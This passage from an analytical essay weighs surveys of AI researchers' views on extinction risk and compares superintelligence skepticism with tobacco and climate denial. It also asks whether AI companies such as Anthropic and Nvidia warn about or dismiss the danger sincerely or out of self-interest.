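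The same caution applies to insiders at AI companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, describes interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of human extinction at about 50 percent, and another, Neel Nanda, put it at 10 percent or more. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-placed people are very worried, but they can't be used to estimate how many of their colleagues share that worry.

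### Agreement on what?

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. It described safety as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Nearly anyone who builds software could support that, including someone who dismisses superintelligence as fantasy.

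*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that half of the respondents to its 2016 survey thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was unlikely or quite unlikely to be broadly correct. The median respondent still gave a 5 percent chance that human-level machines would have an extremely bad effect on humanity in the long run, so researchers can evidently reject a famous argument for the danger without concluding that there is none.

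| Proposition | Share who agree | Respondents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | AI experts | Field |
| There should be more research on AI safety | 72% | AI researchers, 2024 | Portfolio |
| The chance of extinction or similar disempowerment is at least 10% | 51% | AI researchers, 2024 | Portfolio |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | AI experts | Field |
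| Slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future | 34% | AI researchers, 2024 | Portfolio |
| The intelligence explosion argument is probably right | 29% | AI researchers, 2016 | *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* |

Researchers agree most on modest propositions about AI risk, and the agreement disappears as the propositions become more specific. Opinion may have shifted since the alarms of 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, covers an October poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews. The researchers were divided on the pace of progress. Nearly 40 percent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems, 34 percent preferred faster progress, and 29 percent liked the current speed. Thirty percent found it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five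 years, a third found it somewhat plausible, and 8 percent found it not at all plausible. The poll is small, and it took place a month after Coxon's resignation, when few researchers could have avoided the subject.

The IPCC states what climate experts agree on. The nearest equivalent for AI is a series of international reports that governments commissioned. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says its experts "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about AI's capabilities, its risks and how to reduce them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes itself as a synthesis of existing research that doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, its writers or the governments that supported it.

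The evidence suggests that most AI researchers think the risk is worth studying and that AI safety deserves more work than it gets. It doesn't show a consensus that superintelligence is possible, near, dangerous by default or hard to control. A skeptic who says there is nothing to study therefore disagrees with most AI researchers, but one who puts the risk of extinction at 1 percent is well within the range of expert opinion. Even the first skeptic isn't denying a discovery the way a tobacco executive did in 1990, because how much research a risk deserves depends partly on what else the money could do, which a survey of computer scientists can't settle.

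## Does the comparison with tobacco and climate hold?

The most obvious objection to comparing superintelligence skeptics with the tobacco industry is that scientists had measured the harm the tobacco companies denied, but nobody has measured the danger of a superintelligence, because there has never been one. Other objections are that many skeptics oppose the AI industry, that several leading AI companies warn of danger where the tobacco companies denied it, and that a bad motive doesn't make a claim false.

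### Measured harms and forecasts

Doctors could count the smokers who died of lung cancer, and climate scientists can measure ocean temperatures. In *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) call climate change one of the most empirically well-studied risks. By contrast, the evidence about superintelligence consists of arguments, experiments on weaker machines, and the guesses of people who work on those machines.

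Baum counts this uncertainty as a reason for more concern, since doubt is most useful to a company while the evidence is incomplete. The cigarette companies, for example, began their campaign before the evidence against smoking was conclusive. Exxon's scientists were also only making forecasts, but at least two of them warned their superiors of a "super-interglacial" that would make the Earth hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years (Shaw 2023, *Documenting Climate Change Deception*).

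But Exxon's forecasts were good, so a manager there could know something important about the future and keep it quiet. AI researchers disagree enormously about the chance of extinction, so nobody at an AI company can know with the same confidence that a superintelligence would be dangerous. The company may still know things about its present models that it would rather not publish.

Nuclear power may be a closer parallel than tobacco. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) observes that the nuclear industry always played down either the likelihood or the size of a reactor catastrophe. Such accidents are so rare that engineers have to estimate their probability from models. An industry can therefore underestimate that probability without contradicting any record of deaths.

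The lack of measurements weakens the charge of dishonesty much more than it weakens Baum's warning. Anyone who denied in 1990 that cigarettes cause cancer was ignorant or acting in bad faith, but honest disagreement is enough to explain most doubt about superintelligence. The comparison with tobacco better fits some of the harms the technology industry causes today. In a court case in early 2026 about addictive design, experts for Meta and YouTube argued that the evidence was too weak to blame the companies' products. Kayser-Bril likens this argument to the tobacco industry's old call for more research.

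### Skeptics who oppose the industry

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, is a strong counterexample to the claim that skeptics in general resemble scientists on a tobacco company's payroll. She co-wrote *The AI Con*, wants regulators to bring the AI companies "to heel", and rejects both the alarm and the enthusiasm about superintelligence.

In a Big Think essay, "The rise of AI denialism", Louis Rosenberg, the chief executive of Unanimous AI, argued that people who call AI a bubble, or its output "slop", are in the first stage of grief because they fear losing their "cognitive supremacy" to machines. Bender (2026) replied in January with *Resistance Isn't Denialism*. She wrote that critics like her are fighting what the companies are trying to do, and that they are not afraid, uninformed or engaged in wishful thinking. She also objected that "denialism"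 makes the argument about whether AI is a real thing, when she wants to talk about data, labor and the harm done in AI's name.

In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, 2026), the lawyer Richard Stevens argues that Rosenberg's essay describes denial but calls it denialism. Denial, he explains, is a psychological reaction to something unwelcome, whereas denialism is the rejection of established facts despite overwhelming evidence. Stevens accepts that a few statements would count as denialism, such as the claim that AI systems never improve, but says that most critics don't argue like that.

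In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political writer Yascha Mounk defends the term and applies it to a large share of the coverage in respected American media. He sorts this coverage into three grades, beginning with articles that dismiss chatbots as incompetent. He has a point about those articles, because by the autumn of 2026 many published results counted against the claim that AI could do nothing difficult. But someone who denies what AI can do now may not deny that it will be dangerous later, and it was the second kind of denial that concerned Yampolskiy. Rosenberg's essay reverses the tobacco story, since Rosenberg heads an AI company and accuses the industry's critics of denial.

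Bender's hostility to the companies is good evidence that she isn't trying to help them. They could still use her arguments, and Baum expected companies to quote honest skeptics. But if a lobbyist cited her doubts about superintelligence to a committee, someone could respond by quoting her criticism of the lobbyist's employer. Citing Gary Marcus would carry a similar risk. According to Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), he called talk of extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy while welcoming two attempts to hold the industry to account: a letter in which Senator Blumenthal demanded answers from OpenAI about its security lapses, and a lawsuit by the public interest law firm Protect Democracy.

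Some opponents of the industry may help it by accident. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that much of the American left has decided to hate, mock and ignore AI, and has therefore ceded the debate to the right. It cites the writer Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". The companies benefit if people conclude from a phrase like this that there is nothing to regulate, but the phrase doesn't imply that. Bender thinks much the same about the technology and is trying to help write labor and data laws for it.

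### When does a motive matter?

Stevens is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which is best known for promoting intelligent design and whose AI center calls human exceptionalism an "enduring truth". This gives him a reason to hope that machines will never match us. Baum might well be suspicious, since his example of skepticism with a motive other than profit was religious opposition to evolution. But Stevens's motive doesn't affect whether he is right that Rosenberg mixed up denial and denialism, which anyone can check by reading Rosenberg's essay.

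The same goes for people who warn about AI. Many of them belong to overlapping movements: effective altruism; rationalism, which grew up around online discussions of how to reason better; and longtermism, which gives great weight to future generations. Talking Points Memo's *We Need to Talk about AI, the ‘Rationalists’ and ‘Longtermism’* calls the popular versions of these movements a mixture of absurd ideas and says it is worrying that so many people who fear AI belong to them. But the article adds that this doesn't mean AI is fine.

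A motive makes a person's word less reliable, and it also helps us guess what they might have left out. Suppose a company runs ten safety tests on a model and publishes only the seven that the model passes. All seven published results are true. But a laboratory with no reason to hide the failures would have published all ten, and readers would have formed a very different opinion of the model. The company's wish to sell the model doesn't refute any of the seven results, but it gives us a reason to ask how many tests the company ran.

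Motives can also help explain why so many people repeat a bad argument, but only after someone has shown that the argument is bad. In his open letter to Steven Pinker, Alexander calls Pinker's public writing about AI dishonorable, but he answers Pinker's four arguments first. A reader can accept those answers and still think the remarks about honor went too far. Starting with motives is riskier. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) suggests decoding them from people's vocabulary, since one faction speaks of safety, another of ethics, and others of security or economics. A person's vocabulary may reveal who their allies are, but those allies could be right.

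### The companies that warn

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all signed a warning that AI could cause human extinction. No cigarette company ever issued such a warning about its products. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. A skeptic who says there is nothing to fear is contradicting these companies, so this skepticism seems unlikely to serve them.

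In Heatmap's *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026), Robinson Meyer describes Exxon around 1980 in terms that could also fit Anthropic: an enormous company whose products everybody wants, and a researcher there who has become convinced that they threaten humanity with catastrophe. A senior scientist had warned Exxon's executives that the world might have only five to ten years before it faced hard choices about energy. Exxon at first led a large research effort on the climate. In a further passage quoted by Robson in *Artificial insinuations*, Meyer writes that the company's chief executive changed direction in the late 1980s, and executives chose disinformation instead of warning the public. Amodei, by contrast, has been giving the public the kind of warning that Exxon's executives withheld.

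Robson, who thinks fears about the climate are exaggerated, rejects the whole story. He says the campaign amounted to a few newspaper advertisements, and that any conspiracy to hide the subject failed, because everyone has talked about the climate for thirty years. He's right that nobody hid the subject, but a doubt campaign can make a question look unsettled even while people discuss it constantly.

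### Are the warnings self-interested?

Many critics of the industry reply that the warnings are themselves the self-serving message. They disagree about how the companies benefit.

Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) argues that warnings about AI help sell it, whether or not anybody intends this, though the risks may be real. A technology that seems powerful enough to end civilization, he reasons, must also seem able to handle a customer's emails. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public when Jacob Coxon's resignation made headlines. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* adds that a slower pace might suit companies that are burning cash and struggling to finance and build data centers.

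Others see the warnings as a distraction. Kayser-Bril points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of them observed it. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction. Moments later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had written for themselves, and within months she was pushing to weaken the act. In his December 2025 essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan calls the warnings "politics masked as predictions". In his view, they turn questions about warehouse workers and biased algorithms into puzzles about controlling a future machine, and make its builders look like indispensable guardians.

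A third group sees regulatory capture. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy burdens on their competitors, including those that give their models away. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* makes the same complaint on behalf of free, open-source projects. On the right, The Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* alleges a plan for a cartel, in which smaller companies could not afford to comply with the rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want.

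Talking Points Memo's *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?* calls it bizarre that an industry should describe its product as essential, inevitable and quite likely to exterminate us. It points to the rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists, who are common both among the people building AI and among those warning about it. Critics often combine this explanation with the charge that the industry invents the danger to sell shares, but the two are rivals. If the builders belong to a community that sincerely expects catastrophe, they may be wrong, but they aren't making it up. The same site's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* cautions left-leaning critics against dismissing the warnings by reflex.

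The first three explanations also lead to different expectations. O'Sullivan says that the guardian's role requires "minimal regulation", while Ng says that the companies want rules strict enough to hurt their rivals. A company could want light rules for itself and heavy ones for everybody else, but we can check whom the proposed rules would burden. Many of them apply only to the largest models. O'Sullivan himself says that President Biden's 2023 executive order put its strongest obligations on such models, which the companies giving the warnings were building. The order put little burden on start-ups with small models.

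The evidence for distraction is mostly about timing. Kayser-Bril shows that the warnings spread while legislators were working on other harms, but not that the warnings weakened the act. Direct lobbying may be enough to explain why it became weaker. In experiments, individual readers showed little sign of caring less about present harms after reading stories about extinction, but we can't infer from this what happens in a parliament.

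### What the oil companies did next

Baum anticipated part of this in 2018, when he compared the companies' safety research to greenwashing. The oil industry's history supports the comparison. Its companies eventually stopped denying climate change. The New Republic's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, by a climate reporter, recalls that before the Paris talks of 2015, Shell, Saudi Aramco and others announced their support for an effective global agreement. Many of them backed a worldwide carbon tax that nobody had a practical way to introduce. In 2021, a few European companies published fairly plausible plans to cut production, but they later abandoned most of these plans. Throughout, even the greener companies lobbied against actual laws they disliked.

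This is the most convincing version of the charge, because it doesn't require anyone to have invented the danger. The oil companies' warnings about the climate were true, but they carried little risk for the companies, which supported remedies that were unlikely to happen and opposed the ones that were likely. So giving warnings sets AI companies apart from the oil industry before about 2000, but not from the industry after that. How they respond to a particular law matters more.

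### Alexander's reply

Alexander (2026) says in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the stories about sales, distraction and capture are all "clearly false", and gives three reasons.

The first is that experts outside the companies are just as worried. Besides the AI Impacts survey, he cites two of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI, put the chance of destruction at 10 to 50 percent. Yoshua Bengio turned to activism the same year. Others gave up jobs at the companies. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a nonprofit and later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Daniel Kokotajlo left in 2024 and risked about $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticize the company.

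These people show that the companies didn't invent the fear. But the companies could still exploit it, just as they could exploit honest skepticism.

Alexander's second reason is that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies. He found a 62-page record of an October 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would decline, and that he hoped competing organizations would cooperate. He also hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley remembers OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, repeatedly asking how they could raise more money and win.

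This is very good evidence that Amodei believes what he says. It is weaker evidence about the industry, because Brockman was in the same meetings and apparently had other priorities. Even someone who has held an opinion for years may express it more loudly when it becomes profitable.

The third reason is that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb". Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* explains that the public already dislikes AI, and that politicians have seized on the warnings to demand hearings and pauses just when the companies need to grow quickly to justify their valuations. The article concludes that the warnings are a massive failure as marketing. They do help the whistleblowers, who can expect podcast appearances, book deals and jobs in advocacy.

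This argument is weaker than the other two because companies sometimes do stupid things. Grist's *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels* reports that Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. We don't know whether the warnings raised or lowered that valuation. Alexander's argument also doesn't apply to Serazio, who does not allege a plot.

However, Serazio's own research counts against him. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Other recent commercials promote AI for organizing a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If warnings of extinction sold subscriptions, we would expect to see them in the advertisements, where the companies choose every word. Serazio could answer that the commercials are for customers and the warnings are for investors, but then his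 remark about the emails no longer applies.

### If warning and denial are both proof of greed

Critics can accuse a company of using the tobacco strategy if it says its product is safe, and of marketing if it says its product might kill everyone. Either accusation could be true of some company. But a critic who would make one or the other whatever the company said learns nothing from what companies say.

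Suppose that half of AI companies say whatever pays and the other half say what they believe, and that the sincere ones are equally likely to warn or to reassure. The table shows how likely a company is to be in the first group, given what it has said.

| Chance that a company warns if it says whatever pays | Probability that it is such a company, after a warning | After a reassurance |
|---|---|---|
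| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% (warnings sell) | 62% | 29% |
| 20% (reassurance sells) | 29% | 62% |

In the first row, either message could pay equally well, so hearing one doesn't change how suspicious we should be. In the second row, a warning is suspicious, but a reassurance becomes a sign of sincerity. The third row is the tobacco comparison, where the warning looks sincere. If one message raises suspicion, the other must lower it, so no choice of numbers makes both suspicious.

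A critic can reasonably argue that different companies benefit from different messages. Warnings may benefit a company that needs investors to believe in superintelligence, while reassurance may benefit one that sells chips or advertising. Kayser-Bril's theory is similarly specific, since he expects companies to deny the harms people can sue them for today and to dwell on future ones. These theories are respectable if their proponents say in advance what they rule out. Kayser-Bril's seems to rule out an AI investor publicly dismissing the future danger, as Marc Andreessen does.

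Each side in this dispute accuses the other of making claims that no evidence could refute. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, says this of Anthropic's reasons for building what it fears. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, say it of people who fear AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they complain that these critics have no standard argument to answer. A theory about other people's motives should meet the same standard, which is that evidence could refute it.

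### What would tell sincerity from self-interest?

Four kinds of observation would help, because a company that says whatever pays should look different from one that means what it says.

| Observation | If the company says whatever pays | If it means what it says |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that cost it money | Rare | It makes them when the facts call for them |
| What its leaders said before they had a stake | Nothing, or something else | Much the same as now |
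| What its people say in private | Less alarm than in its warnings, or more than in its reassurances | Much the same as in public |
| Binding rules | It opposes those that would cost it most | If it warns, it accepts rules that bind it; if it reassures, it accepts rules that cost little unless it is wrong |

Anthropic is the obvious company to test among those that warn of the danger, and Jensen Huang's Nvidia is a good one to test among those that dismiss it.

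A statement is better evidence of sincerity when it goes against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's warnings have led to hearings and calls for a pause, which seem likely to hurt a company about to sell shares. But the warnings may also have attracted investors, so it is hard to tell whether they go against the company's interest. Coxon's statement is easier to judge, since he gave up his unvested shares to make it. Huang's reassurances serve Nvidia's interest, because it sells more chips when nobody slows down AI development. Olson reports that Huang has also said that AI has finally become smarter than humans, a claim that helps sales too. He may be sincere, but statements that help his company can't show it.

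**Earlier views.** Amodei passes this test as well as anyone could. It is hard to apply to Huang, who has run Nvidia since 1993, because he would need to have commented on superintelligence before AI became important to the business. Some people who dismiss the danger also pass. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, was publicly arguing against an indefinite pause in AI development in 2023, two years before the company existed. People on both sides can therefore pass, which is a good sign that the test measures sincerity and not just agreement with the person applying it.

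Insiders report that people at Anthropic are more worried in private than the company is in public, the opposite of what we should expect if the warnings were marketing. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* reports Coxon as saying that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding phrases for the press and express fear privately, and Samuel Marks as saying that more senior employees are generally more concerned. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that current employees of AI companies, especially Anthropic, are under pressure not to talk about extinction. He argues that a company using extinction as a sales pitch would hardly discourage its staff from making that pitch.

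A company might still want to control its message, and Coxon and Marks are both worried themselves, so they may notice worry more readily in others. But if they are right, even a company famous for its warnings could be understating how alarmed its staff are, as the tobacco companies did. There is no comparable testimony about Nvidia's private opinions.

Amodei has published a framework under which the government could block the release of a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's. The company has also drafted a bill that, according to Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, would let regulators step in only if a model might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Zeteo unfairly concludes that Anthropic thinks AI should have permission to kill 50 people; a law on catastrophes doesn't make smaller disasters legal. But the high thresholds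 do make the bill easier for Anthropic to support. TechCentral.ie also reports that the company refused to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, which is hard to reconcile with its call for outside evaluators.

The hardest fact for Anthropic to explain is that it keeps building the technology. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists the usual reasons: the benefits may outweigh the risks, nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it, and a company that stopped would leave the field to less careful rivals. The last reason could be sincere, because each company in a race may prefer that everyone stop and still refuse to stop alone. But a company that only wanted to win would give the same reason. We can tell the difference by seeing whether the company would accept a rule that stopped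 everyone.

Amodei asked for something like that in September 2026, when he called for an industry-wide slowdown. President Trump rejected it at once, so Anthropic has not had to abide by it. The proposal may turn out to be like the oil companies' support for a carbon tax, which was easy to give because the tax was never going to be enacted. California provides better evidence because its legislature was about to act. In 2024 Anthropic asked for changes that softened SB 1047, then told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed the milder safety law that he signed. Anthropic has therefore supported regulation more than the oil companies usually did, but less than we might expect from people who think there is a serious chance that their product will kill everyone.

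A company that dismisses the danger needs a different test, which is whether it accepts rules that would cost it very little if it is right. If Huang sincerely thinks the danger is imaginary, he has good reason to oppose most rules against it, so his opposition to them doesn't count against him. But if he is right, it would cost Nvidia very little to report dangerous incidents, or to be liable for any catastrophe that its chips or models helped to cause, since it would owe nothing unless a catastrophe happened. Huang generally advises AI companies not to ask for more regulation, but he hasn't yet faced a choice about a law of this kind.
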